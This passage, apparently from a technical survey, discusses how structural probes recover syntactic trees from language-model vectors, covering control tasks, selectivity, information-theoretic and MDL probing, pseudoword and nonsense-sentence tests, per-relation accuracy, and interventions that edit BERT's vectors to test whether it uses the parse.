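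The random-tree control rules out memorised sentences as the source of the probes' scores, but not learned rules. Real trees follow regularities, such as "articles attach to a nearby noun", that a probe might learn from its training set. The control can't test for this because random trees have no rules to learn.

### Counting the weights

Hewitt and Manning's scores stopped improving once the probe's matrix reached a rank of 64 or 128, so a small matrix can also limit memorising without lowering the score. A probe has fewer degrees of freedom than weights, because rotating its output doesn't change any distances. For word vectors of *d* numbers and a matrix of rank *k*, this removes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 degrees of freedom from the *kd* weights.

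| Matrix *B* | Weights | Weights minus rotations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, rank 64 | 49,152 | 47,136 |
| BERT-base, full rank | 589,824 | 295,296 |
| BERT-large, rank 64 | 65,536 | 63,520 |
| BERT-large, full rank | 1,048,576 | 524,800 |

Even a rank-64 probe has too many weights for its size alone to rule out memorization. Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probe has about 46,000 weights (45 rows of 1,024), and it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

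Their bilinear probe is the closest relative of the structural probe. Multiplying out the squared distance between two words gives

hᵢᵀAhᵢ + hⱼᵀAhⱼ − 2hⱼᵀAhᵢ

Only the last term involves both words, and it is a bilinear score with a symmetric matrix. The bilinear probe reached 82.4% on its control task at full rank, so a full-rank structural probe might also memorise a good deal about word types. However, symmetry restricts the structural probe. If it moves *ate* close to *milk*, it also moves *milk* close to *ate*, whereas the bilinear probe can assign each word's head independently.

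A baseline can also drop the matrix and measure distances between the unmapped vectors, which leaves nothing to train. On one set of controlled sentences in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, this baseline did as well as both the structural and the polar probe, so training the probes did not improve accuracy there.

### The sentence already determines the tree

A more basic objection is that the question behind control tasks is badly posed. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A language model computes its vectors from the sentence, and processing can't add information about the sentence's grammar. It need not lose any either. If no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector, which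 is a mild assumption, one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence. Therefore

information about the tree in the vectors = information about the tree in the sentence

The equation holds for BERT and also for a network with random weights, as long as its vectors are all different. Finding syntax in the vectors is therefore not a discovery. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between extracting a structure and learning the task, and that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train.

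Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks as such. The part-of-speech control can be solved optimally without a trained probe, by looking up each word's tag in the training set and guessing the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memorising, since people also learn much of their language by heart. Hewitt and Liang had found that a multilayer probe often mistook names ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals, and that a linear probe did so less. They took this to mean that the multilayer probe, which is less selective, misrepresents the model. Pimentel and colleagues give more weight to the multilayer probe's better overall accuracy.

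"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compares BERT's vectors with vectors that depend only on the word and not its context, instead of using control tasks. Using multilingual BERT and eleven languages, it estimates how much each kind of vector reduces uncertainty about the type of a given dependency link. In English, the uncertainty is 4.48 bits without any vectors, 1.00 bits with fixed fastText vectors and 0.45 bits with BERT. BERT's gain over fastText, 0.55 bits or 12% of the initial uncertainty, is the largest in any of the languages. For parts of speech, BERT does better than fastText in only five of the eleven. The probes receive the two linked words in advance, so the results show how well the vectors predict the type of a link, not which words are linked.

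The theorem is correct, but Hewitt and Manning's claim is about what a single linear map can recover. An encrypted sentence contains as much information about its parse tree as the original, yet no linear map would recover distances from it. Pimentel and colleagues grant that a model may make syntax easier to extract. They say they know of almost no attempt to define "easier" and recommend that later work do so.

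### Counting effort as well as accuracy

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) defines how easily a probe can extract labels from word vectors by the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the vectors, when the sender has both. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of one half takes 1 bit and a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.015.

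Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the code length must account for it. In the online version, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next portion. They repeat this, retraining on everything sent so far, until she has sent all the labels. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. In the variational version, Alice sends the weights directly, and weights that need little precision take fewer bits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes these as the two standard methods.

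Voita and Titov applied both to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's random tags and a probe with two hidden layers. The table shows the variational code length in kilobits. Encoding the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
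| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags differ by 5.6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, the probe scores higher on random tags than on real ones, but the code is still shorter for the real ones. The code lengths also stayed stable when Voita and Titov changed the probe's size, so settings don't need to be picked by hand.

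Applying this to a structural probe would require assigning a probability to each possible tree, because the probe outputs only distances. Assigning a probability to each distance separately would be wasteful. A 20-word sentence has 190 distances, but its whole tree is one of 20¹⁸ possibilities and takes at most 78 bits to specify. A simpler check, based on the online code, is to train the distance probe on 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the parsed sentences and see how fast its correlation rises. If BERT already arranges words by tree distance, a few sentences should be enough to find most of the probe's matrix.

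### Information beyond the word itself

*Conditional probing* (2021) addresses another weakness of comparing scores. Researchers usually subtract a baseline's score from the model's score, for example layer 0's from layer 16's. A later layer can gain information about context while losing information about the word's identity, so the difference in scores may hide the gain. Conditional probing gives the probe both vectors, joined end to end, and compares it with a probe that receives the baseline vector and a string of zeros. Since both probes have the baseline, any improvement comes from what the later layer adds.

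The method measures information relative to what a chosen family of probes can use, so Pimentel's equation doesn't apply. Processing can make information more usable even though it can't create any. To apply this to a structural probe, one could concatenate each word's layer 0 and layer 16 vectors and train a matrix with twice as many columns. The gain in score over layer 0 alone would measure how much information about tree distance a linear map can read from layer 16 beyond what it reads from the word's form.

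### Control tasks depend on the vectors too

Control tasks rest on the assumption that the model's vectors can't contain the random answers, so the probe must learn them all itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. If the probe learned every answer itself, it would score the same on both.

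| Probe | Real tags, GPT-2 | Random tags, GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Two-layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

The two-layer probe's control accuracy fell from 69.58 on trained GPT-2 to 45.71 on GPT-2 with random weights. The accuracy of the prompting method, which learns a short series of vectors to place before the text and uses GPT-2's own output as the answer, fell from 74.48 to 7.66. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.80, but it also learns the least by itself, scoring about as well on the random network as always guessing the most common tag. A control score thus partly measures how easily a probe can read word identity from the vectors.

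The same effect appears in constituency parsing. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa-style models on artificial text from a probabilistic grammar, so that meaning could not help with syntax. Their probe predicted how the depth of the smallest phrase containing two neighbouring words changes from one pair to the next. The control gave each word type a random value of −1, 0 or 1. The table shows accuracy on Penn Treebank sentences for the model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads.

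| Layer | Linear, real | Linear, control | Linear, selectivity | Two-layer, real | Two-layer, control | Two-layer, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.606 | 0.758 | −0.152 | 0.616 | 0.861 | −0.245 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.677 | 0.083 | 0.771 | 0.793 | −0.022 |
| 3 | 0.796 | 0.626 | 0.170 | 0.810 | 0.667 | 0.143 |
| 6 | 0.803 | 0.608 | 0.195 | 0.815 | 0.653 | 0.162 |
| 9 | 0.801 | 0.595 | 0.206 | 0.810 | 0.693 | 0.117 |
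| 12 | 0.799 | 0.608 | 0.191 | 0.776 | 0.687 | 0.089 |

The linear probe is more selective at every layer, although the two-layer probe is usually slightly more accurate. From layer 3 to layer 9, the linear probe's selectivity rises by 0.036, but its accuracy on the real task rises by only 0.005. Most of the increase in selectivity comes from a lower control score, as word identity becomes harder to read. A graph of selectivity alone would make the model seem to keep building syntax in layers where the probe recovers hardly any more of it.

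### Selectivity and the shape of the vectors

A low control score supports one part of the claim about geometry. If a matrix of a given size can't fit random trees even on its training sentences, but one of the same size fits dependency trees well on new sentences, then some regularity must connect the vectors to the trees.

A probe that fits parse trees much better than random trees may not be detecting grammar. In the experiment with random trees, probes of the same kind fitted distances between word positions with a correlation of 0.979, better than they fitted dependency trees, and distances in WordNet with a correlation of 0.803. They fitted all three far better than random trees. Random trees remove position, word class, meaning and grammar together, so the comparison can't show which of these a probe relies on. Agarwal and colleagues instead designed a control probe to measure the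 general quality of the vectors, and *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tests the role of meaning with invented words.

Selectivity also can't show that a model encodes the tree as distances. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe finds heads without requiring any particular distance between unlinked words, and it too scores above its control. A structural probe could have high selectivity in UUAS even if only the short distances between vectors were right, as in the half-and-half code. Selectivity measured by distance correlation would be better evidence, because it depends on the long paths too.

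A harder control would use trees that follow an invented rule instead of no rule. One could link each word after the first to the nearest earlier word with a different part of speech, or to the word just before it if there is none. These links would form a tree for every sentence. A probe could learn the rule from parts of speech and positions, which word vectors contain, but the trees would not be real parses. If a distance probe fitted these trees as well as dependency trees, its usual score would reflect what a linear map can build from parts of speech and positions. If it did much worse, the vectors would have to be arranged for the real trees in particular.

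## How far the probes rely on word meaning and word order

A probe could link *milk* to *drinks* because the model's vectors encode the parse, because people drink milk, or because the two words are adjacent. In ordinary text, syntax, meaning and word order usually predict the same link. To separate these explanations, researchers have tested probes on sentences in which word meanings don't indicate the parse or the nearest word is not the one to link.

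### Sentences with invented words

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) rewrote the test sentences of the English Web Treebank with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. Adding regular English endings to a set of pseudowords gave 1,361 word forms, which replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of the same grammatical form. For example, "She eats apples and pears and drinks milk" might become "She blicks wugs and zibs and feps gorm". The parse tree and function words such as *and* stay the same.

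The researchers trained their probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions of 1,398 others. They used the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They scored the structural probe by distance correlation, and a second probe, the same kind of matrix trained with a parser's loss, by UUAS.

When the probe was trained with the parser's loss, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. All three still beat the baselines, and even on pseudowords BERT led a baseline of fixed word vectors and position vectors by 20.4 points. For the structural probe, the researchers compared the models with a baseline that ignores the words and always predicts the links most common in sentences of the same length.

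| Model | Lead in distance correlation, ordinary words | Lead, pseudowords | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

The baseline scores the same on both versions, so BERT's correlation itself fell by 0.041 and RoBERTa's by 0.057. The percentages are large partly because the original leads were small. GPT-2 did worse, with a correlation of 0.580 on pseudowords, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

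The researchers concluded that the probes use cues from meaning, but they made no claim about how much syntax BERT encodes, because the drop might come from the probes. They also warned that even a near-perfect score would be weaker evidence than it seems, because five words can form only 125 different trees without directions or labels, and some of these are much more common than others. With directions and 36 relation types, there are just over a billion possible trees.

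However, pseudowords also remove grammatical information, which may explain part of the drop. The verb *put* normally needs an object and a place, but *blicks* doesn't show what should follow it, and its ending fits a plural noun as well as a verb. A model can work out the word's class only from the rest of the sentence, where most of the other content words are just as uninformative.

Pseudowords are also strange input for the model, because they probably never appeared in its training data and it splits them into pieces that occur in other words. The researchers used only the vector of a split word's first piece, which for many pseudowords may be an arbitrary fragment. The ending that marks a plural or a verb form can affect this vector only through attention. In a GPT-style model, the ending can't affect the vector at all, because the ending comes later in the text.

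Training the probe on pseudowords as well would help to explain the drop in performance. If the probe then parsed new pseudoword sentences well, the drop would have come from what it had learned from ordinary text. The researchers recommend this experiment but did not have enough pseudowords to run it.

### Nonsense made of real words

Sentences such as Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" are nonsense but contain only familiar words. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) built such sentences in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. They replaced each content word with one that appears elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same types of dependents. A verb with an object could therefore only be replaced by another verb that takes an object. They then used rules for each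 language to correct details such as the choice between *a* and *an*.

They trained DepProbe, which combines a distance probe with a classifier for relation types, on ordinary sentences and tested it on both kinds. The table shows the share of words that were assigned the correct head (UAS) for multilingual BERT and for mGPT, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right.

| Language | BERT, ordinary | BERT, drop on nonsense | mGPT, ordinary | mGPT, drop on nonsense |
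|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

Outside Arabic, the probe lost 3 to 7 points. Some of this loss may come from errors in the sentences, since two annotators judged about a fifth of a small English sample ungrammatical. mGPT lost more than BERT in every language. Arps and colleagues suggest that this is because context matters more when the words are uninformative, and mGPT has only the context to the left of each word.

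In English, RoBERTa and GPT-2 both lost 3.6 points. The pseudoword study used sentences from the same treebank and larger versions of these two models, plus BERT, and found an average loss of 15.4 points. The two studies used different probes and scores, so the losses can't be compared exactly. But the gap suggests that most of the pseudoword drop comes from the unfamiliar strings and the grammatical information they lack, and less from implausible meaning. In support of this, the probe did worse when replacements had to match only in part of speech, so that a verb without an object could replace one with an object, than it did on the more carefully built nonsense.

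An earlier experiment on phrase structure supports the same conclusion. In 2022, Arps and colleagues randomly exchanged phrases between Penn Treebank sentences while keeping the syntactic structure, and probes on four transformer models remained accurate.

### Long links, deep links and intervening nouns

In 2025, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* took the opposite approach of keeping the words ordinary and varying the structure. The researchers trained structural and polar probes on the English Web Treebank, using layer 16 of BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They then tested them on 80,000 generated sentences with one to three levels of nesting:

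- prepositional phrases: "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- clauses inside clauses: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- clauses that follow one another: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

They also lengthened simple sentences with adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun that could be mistaken for the subject.

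The probes' accuracy on the link between subject and verb fell by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the two were only three positions apart. Depth also lowered accuracy, both in the generated sentences and in the treebank. Linear distance outweighed depth in nested clauses, where the probes did better on the deeper pairs because the innermost subject and verb are adjacent and the outermost are furthest apart.

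Prepositional phrases cause parsing errors by placing a noun that isn't the subject next to the verb. In "The mouse by the cat moves", *mouse* is the subject, but *cat* is next to *moves*. The polar probe often linked the verb to both nouns, and it produced more wrong parses than right ones. A tree has no loops, so a tree with both links must leave out the true link between *mouse* and *cat*. The probes also made errors on the link between the preposition and its noun.

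This result qualifies the Stanford NLP illustration, in which the subject and verb stayed close in BERT-large's probe space however many nouns came between them. Even when the subject is close to the verb, an intervening noun can be too close to the verb as well. BERT-large made this error less often than the left-to-right models in the 2025 experiment.

The probe made more errors when the two nouns had the same number. In "The mouse by the cat moves", either noun could be the subject of *moves* based on number, whereas in "The mouse by the cats moves" only *mouse* fits. The researchers contrast this with earlier work on word prediction, which found that a model is more confident of the right verb form when an intervening noun has the same number as the subject. The two effects are compatible because a second singular noun is another reason to expect a singular verb but removes a clue to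 which noun is the subject. The probe's errors also increased when the researchers changed the verb so that it disagreed with its subject, which further suggests that the distances partly depend on agreement.

### Surprising words and unfamiliar words

The same study measured each word's surprisal, the negative log of the probability that the model gives the word based on the preceding text. In the treebank, surprisal had little or no effect on whether the probes found a link. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict when the probes would succeed from linear distance, depth and the surprisal of both words, and surprisal mattered least. In generated sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly with the verb's surprisal and fell slightly with the subject's. The researchers inferred that probes should generalize better to nonsense than to sentences with long or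 deep links.

The pseudoword result is compatible with this because a surprising word can still be familiar to the model. In "She ate apples and pears and drank paint", *paint* is surprising, but the model has learned that it can be a noun, and the surrounding words are normal. In the pseudoword sentences, each pseudoword and most of its neighbours are unfamiliar. A study of single surprising words in normal sentences therefore can't predict what happens when nearly all the content words are unfamiliar.

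The nonsense sentences made of real words are a fairer test of the inference, because they raise surprisal throughout the sentence while keeping the words familiar. Arps and colleagues confirmed that these sentences were harder for the models to predict, using perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal per token) and a version of it adapted to BERT. In every setting, perplexity was higher for the nonsense version in at least three quarters of the sentence pairs. The probes kept most of their accuracy, as predicted in the 2025 study, but they did lose some. Unlikely combinations throughout a sentence therefore lower their accuracy, an effect that can't be seen from word-by-word surprisal in normal text. The probes lose more accuracy when the words themselves are unknown.

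### Forty-two relations scored separately

In August 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues calculated the share of true links that the structural probe found for each of 42 relations in the Penn Treebank, for BERT-base and four other models. The table lists some of these relations, ordered from the best group to the worst for BERT-base. The distance column gives the linear distance within which 90% of a relation's links fall.

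| Relation | Example | Training links | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed expression | "as well as" | 1,393 | 1 | top |
| passive auxiliary | "was sold" | 7,448 | 2 | top |
| relative clause | "cookies that I baked" | 7,686 | 9 | lower middle |
| coordination | "apples and pears" | 24,378 | 13 | lower middle |
| loosely joined clause | "I learned my lesson: don't forget" | 1,643 | 17 | bottom |
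| adverbial clause | "burned because I forgot them" | 6,210 | 17 | bottom |

Frequency in training doesn't explain how the relations rank. Adverbial clauses have almost four times as many training links as loosely joined clauses but score lower, while fixed expressions are rare and score among the highest.

Coenen and colleagues found that links in fixed expressions and passives were among the longest in BERT-large's probe space, and links to adverbial clauses among the shortest. The relations that the probe recovers best can therefore be those with lengths furthest from the ideal of 1. A spanning tree only needs the correct link to be shorter than the alternatives, and the verb of an adverbial clause may also be close to several other words.

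Averaged over relations, accuracy falls steeply over the first few words of linear distance and then levels off. Vigneaux and colleagues approximated this for each relation by

accuracy at distance δ ≈ *a* + *b* ln δ

Linear distance affects the probe's accuracy more for some relations than for others. The formula fits some relations, such as negation and auxiliaries, almost perfectly, but it fits others badly. For example, accuracy on clauses that complete a verb, as in "I think he needs cookies", hardly changes with distance.

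Their other explanation is the variety of a relation's heads. Articles attach almost only to nouns, while a preposition can attach to a noun, a verb or an adjective. To measure this variety, they used a form of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links that have *x* as their head, and Z(x, y) is the cosine between fixed vectors for the two words, with negative values set to zero. Suppose a relation has only two heads, *eat* and *drink*, which are equally common and have a similarity of 0.8. The inner sum is then 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for each head, and H is about 0.15 bits. If their similarity were 0, H would be 1 bit. Ordinary entropy, which ignores similarity, is 1 bit in both cases.

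A regression for BERT-base, which gave more weight to relations with more links, produced

accuracy ≈ 1.045 − 0.082 H − 0.252 (mean of log distance) + 0.163 (spread of log distance)

Each additional bit of variety in the heads is associated with a drop of about 8 points. Doubling all of a relation's distances is associated with a drop of about 17 points, since it adds ln 2 to the mean log distance and leaves the spread unchanged. The coefficient on the spread is positive because, for a given mean, a wider spread usually means a larger share of short links.

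The three quantities account for 73.6% of the variation between relations for BERT-base, and for 61% to 75% in all five models. Without the spread, the figure for BERT-base falls to 69.4%. The variety of the dependents had no similar effect. The result hardly changed when the researchers used BERT's own vectors to measure similarity between heads.

Vigneaux and colleagues take the effect of head variety as a sign that the models represent grammatical relations less abstractly than a grammar does, since a fully abstract relation would hold equally well for any words. This would fit an encoding in which the probe's directions depend partly on particular words. But relations with varied heads may also be harder for any parser, because they can be more ambiguous. A preposition after a verb and its object, as in "She saw the man with a telescope", has several possible heads, while an article before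 a noun usually has only one. Comparing the probe with a full parser, relation by relation, would show how much of the effect comes from this ambiguity. The regression also has only 42 data points, all from English newspaper text, with a single probe for each point in each model.

### A model that learned from shuffled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa models on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence so that no word kept its original place. These models could still learn which words occur together, but not how English orders them. The researchers also trained a model only on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it could learn neither.

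The researchers then trained parsing probes on the models' vectors, using Penn Treebank trees, and measured how often the probes chose the right head for a word. They also measured how often the models gave a word's grammatical form a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. This second test requires no probe, and guessing would score 50%.

| Training text | Linear probe | Multilayer probe | Verb agreement past other nouns | Grammatical against ungrammatical pairs |
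|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 57.2 | 79.4 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Random words | 57.3 | 80.1 | 65.4 | 50.1 |

The shuffled model did much worse at choosing verb forms, but the probes still found most of the heads. The probes did just as well on the model trained on random words, which had no text to learn grammar from. Most of their accuracy on these two models must therefore come from what the probes learned from parsed sentences, using each word's identity and position.

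The structural probe's UUAS never exceeded 9.3 on the same shuffled model. The regression by Vigneaux and colleagues explained only 19.5% of the differences between relations on that model, and the coefficient for mean log distance shrank from −0.252 to −0.002. Fixed expressions were among the best relations for BERT but among the worst for the shuffled model, as one might expect for phrases that depend on word order. The researchers conclude that the effects of distance and head variety are not artefacts of the score or properties of the treebank alone.

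However, the score is so low that it may not reflect the model's lack of grammar. Random trees contain just under two of a sentence's true links on average, which gives a score of about 9.6 on the development set, and the probe did no better. Even ELMo's layer 0, which has no context, reached 26.8 on the same treebank. The shuffled model's starting vectors, which hold each word's identity and position, scored near 9.

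Sinha and colleagues got a score of 57.2 from a shuffled model with a linear parsing probe, so the vectors must contain something that a linear method can use for parsing. A problem in training the structural probe, or in matching the model's tokens to the treebank's words, would therefore explain a chance-level score better than missing grammar does, although the published results don't identify such a problem. If the probe is guessing, the regression has almost nothing to explain, and random trees would produce the same flat distance effect. The comparison shows that the distance effect isn't inevitable, but not that it depends on a model's knowledge of word order.

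### Errors of the probe, its training data or the model

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* lists several possible reasons for the errors on long and deep links. Most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, so training may bias the probe toward them. The model may encode syntax in a curved form that a linear map distorts. Or the model may not represent these structures correctly.

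Comparing the two probes gives some evidence that the training method is partly responsible. The polar probe's accuracy on subject-verb links fell more slowly with linear distance than the structural probe's, although both used the same vectors and training sentences, so the vectors must contain information about these links that the structural probe misses. The structural probe can use word position as a shortcut, since a linear map can recover distances between word positions almost perfectly and nearby words are usually close in the tree. The researchers suggest training on controlled sentences with long and deep links, where this shortcut would fail more often.

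The errors after a prepositional phrase probably come partly from the models, because BERT-large made fewer of them than the left-to-right models. A left-to-right model could still parse "The mouse by the cat moves" correctly, since it has processed both nouns by the time it reaches the verb. It could place *moves* one step from *mouse* and two from *cat*. But BERT-large can also use the verb to adjust both nouns' vectors, which gives it more ways to separate them. The models differ in size and training text too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction.

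The results on nonsense sentences made of real words make it less likely that the probe's errors on pseudowords come mainly from a general dependence on plausible meaning, but they don't show whether the probe or the model is at fault. BERT might place an unknown verb and its object at the right distance, but along directions that the probe does not use because it was trained only on known words. BERT might also fail to represent the unknown word as a verb. A part-of-speech probe trained on pseudowords could help to distinguish these cases. If it identified the verbs correctly while the distance probe misplaced them, BERT would have represented them as verbs, and the error would lie either in how it linked them to other words or in how the distance probe measured those links.

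## How trees form across layers and whether the model uses them

A probe can recover the right tree from a model that never uses it. For instance, a model might place *moves* close to its subject *mouse* in the middle layers, yet choose between *move* and *moves* based on the nearest noun. Scoring parts of the tree at each layer gives evidence about how it forms, but testing whether the model uses it takes different experiments. Researchers can change the tree inside the model and see whether the predictions change, or compare probe scores with the model's grammatical judgements.

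### Small phrases before the main clause

*Derivational Probing* scores two parts of each tree separately. In "The concert caused a major stir", the main-clause links join the root verb, *caused*, to its direct dependents, *concert* and *stir*. The phrase links join *the* to *concert*, and *a* and *major* to *stir*. A bottom-up model would complete the phrases in lower layers and the main clause in higher ones, and a top-down model would do the reverse.

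The researchers trained distance probes on BERT-base and BERT-large with 40,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, parsed automatically. For each part of the tree they then calculated an expected layer:

E = Σ ℓ × (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))

S(ℓ) is the UUAS on that part when the probe can use the layers up to ℓ. The formula averages the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers where the score rises more. The table shows invented scores for a four-layer model.

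| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links inside the subject | 40 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Main-clause links | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 2.33 |

The subject score rises by 30 points at layer 1 and by 10 at layer 2, so its expected layer is (1 × 30 + 2 × 10) / 40 = 1.25. Both parts end at the same score, but the main clause reaches it later.

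In both sizes of BERT and all four sentence types tested, the main-clause links had the highest expected layer, which fits a bottom-up process. In GPT-2 small and medium, the expected layers of the two parts were close together, as if the parts formed in parallel.

Linear distance could explain some of BERT's pattern. Main-clause links are often longer than phrase links (*caused* is three positions from *stir*, but *the* is next to *concert*), and probes find short links more easily. BERT might resolve short links before long ones, wherever they are in the tree. Comparing phrase links and main-clause links of the same length would test this. The loss printed in the paper may also contribute, because it uses plain distance instead of squared distance. Plain distance can't exactly fit the tree distances around a word with three neighbours, and the root verb often has at least three, so the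 probe may be least suited to the links that appeared last.

The researchers also tested whether BERT's preference for grammatical sentences depends on the layer where the links in the main clause form. They gave it 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with *avoids*. BERT-base gave the grammatical version a higher probability in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. Compared with each model's successes, the main-clause links formed earlier when BERT-base failed and later when BERT-large failed. The researchers infer that the main clause is best assembled within a certain range of layers.

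This inference rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models' results point in opposite directions. The error bars show how much the results vary between five training runs of the probe, not between sentences. In the illustrated examples, both failures have two plural nouns, as in "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", while both successes have a plural subject and a singular second noun. With two plural nouns, *avoid* is correct whichever noun the model treats as the subject, so linking the verb to the wrong noun can't explain the failure. Probes also make more mistakes when the two nouns are both singular or both plural, which could account for the difference in timing.

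### How a left-to-right model changes its parse

A model such as GPT-2 builds a tree across words as well as layers, and it can't revise the vectors of earlier words. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, found that GPT-2 XL still matched BERT-base on distance correlation, at 0.85. In "Even though the band left the party went on", for example, the probe first links *party* to *left*, as if the band had left a party. GPT-2 then gives *went* a vector closer to that of *party* than the vector of *left* is. The minimum spanning tree now runs through *went* and no longer links *left* to *party*, although neither of their vectors has changed.

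The distance between *left* and *party* still fits the incorrect parse, in which they are one edge apart, whereas in the correct parse they are two edges apart. A left-to-right model can therefore have a high UUAS even though some of its distances reflect a parse that later words ruled out.

### Changing the tree inside BERT

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested whether BERT uses the tree by replacing it with another one. They chose sentences with two valid parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where either *were* or *was* can fill the blank. With *were*, the woman saw that the boy and the dog were both falling. With *was*, she saw the boy, and the dog was falling. In trees that follow Universal Dependencies, the two readings have different distances:

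| Pair | Distance with *were* | Distance with *was* |
|---|---|---|
| *boy*–*dog* | 1 | 3 |
| *boy*–*falling* | 1 | 2 |
| *dog*–*falling* | 2 | 1 |
| *saw*–*boy* | 2 | 1 |

The intervention has five steps:

1. Run BERT on the sentence up to a chosen layer and copy the word vectors.
2. Apply a probe trained on that layer and calculate its loss against one of the two parses, for example the one with *were*.
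3. Keep the probe fixed and change the word vectors slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeat until the loss has stopped improving for 5,000 steps.
4. Run the remaining layers on the changed vectors and record the probabilities of plural and singular verbs in the blank.
5. Start again from the original vectors and do the same with the other parse.

Step 3 is ordinary probe training turned around. Training changes the probe's weights to fit the vectors, while the intervention changes the vectors *z* to fit the probe:

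z ← z − ε ∇L(probe(z), chosen parse)

where ε sets the size of the step. If BERT uses the tree that the probe finds, the *were* parse should make plural verbs more likely than the *was* parse does.

Tucker and colleagues tried this on 243 such sentences with BERT-large. They used a three-layer, non-linear distance probe to edit the vectors at different layers. At any layer from 4 to 21, moving the vectors towards the *were* parse made plural verbs more likely than moving them towards the *was* parse did. A second set of 60 sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", gave similar results. Moving the vectors towards the parse in which the vet ran made adverbs such as *suddenly* more likely, and moving them towards the parse in which the dog scratched the vet made words such as *she* more likely. Edits with linear distance probes had a weaker effect. Edits with depth probes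 had no consistent effect, even though those probes predicted depth well.

Such an edit can produce vectors that no real sentence would, like the small changes to an image that fool a classifier. Tucker and colleagues answer that they only moved BERT between two valid readings, and that the predictions changed in the way grammar requires. This answers the worry about arbitrary changes well, but it doesn't show what information the edit changed. The *were* parse brings *boy* and *dog* closer together, and the edit might do this partly by changing information about word position. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) raises a similar concern about its own interventions on OpenAI's GPT-OSS, because a description based on linear position approximated the model nearly as well as one based on more abstract roles. One could test this in BERT by editing the vectors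 towards a tree that brings *boy* and *dog* together for no grammatical reason and checking whether *were* still becomes more likely.

Researchers can also remove a property instead of changing it. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses concept erasure to delete syntactic features from a model, then compares the model's predictions before and after. Erasure can show that a model needs the deleted information, while replacing one parse with another also tests whether the predictions follow the new parse.

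### Why redundant copies can hide an effect

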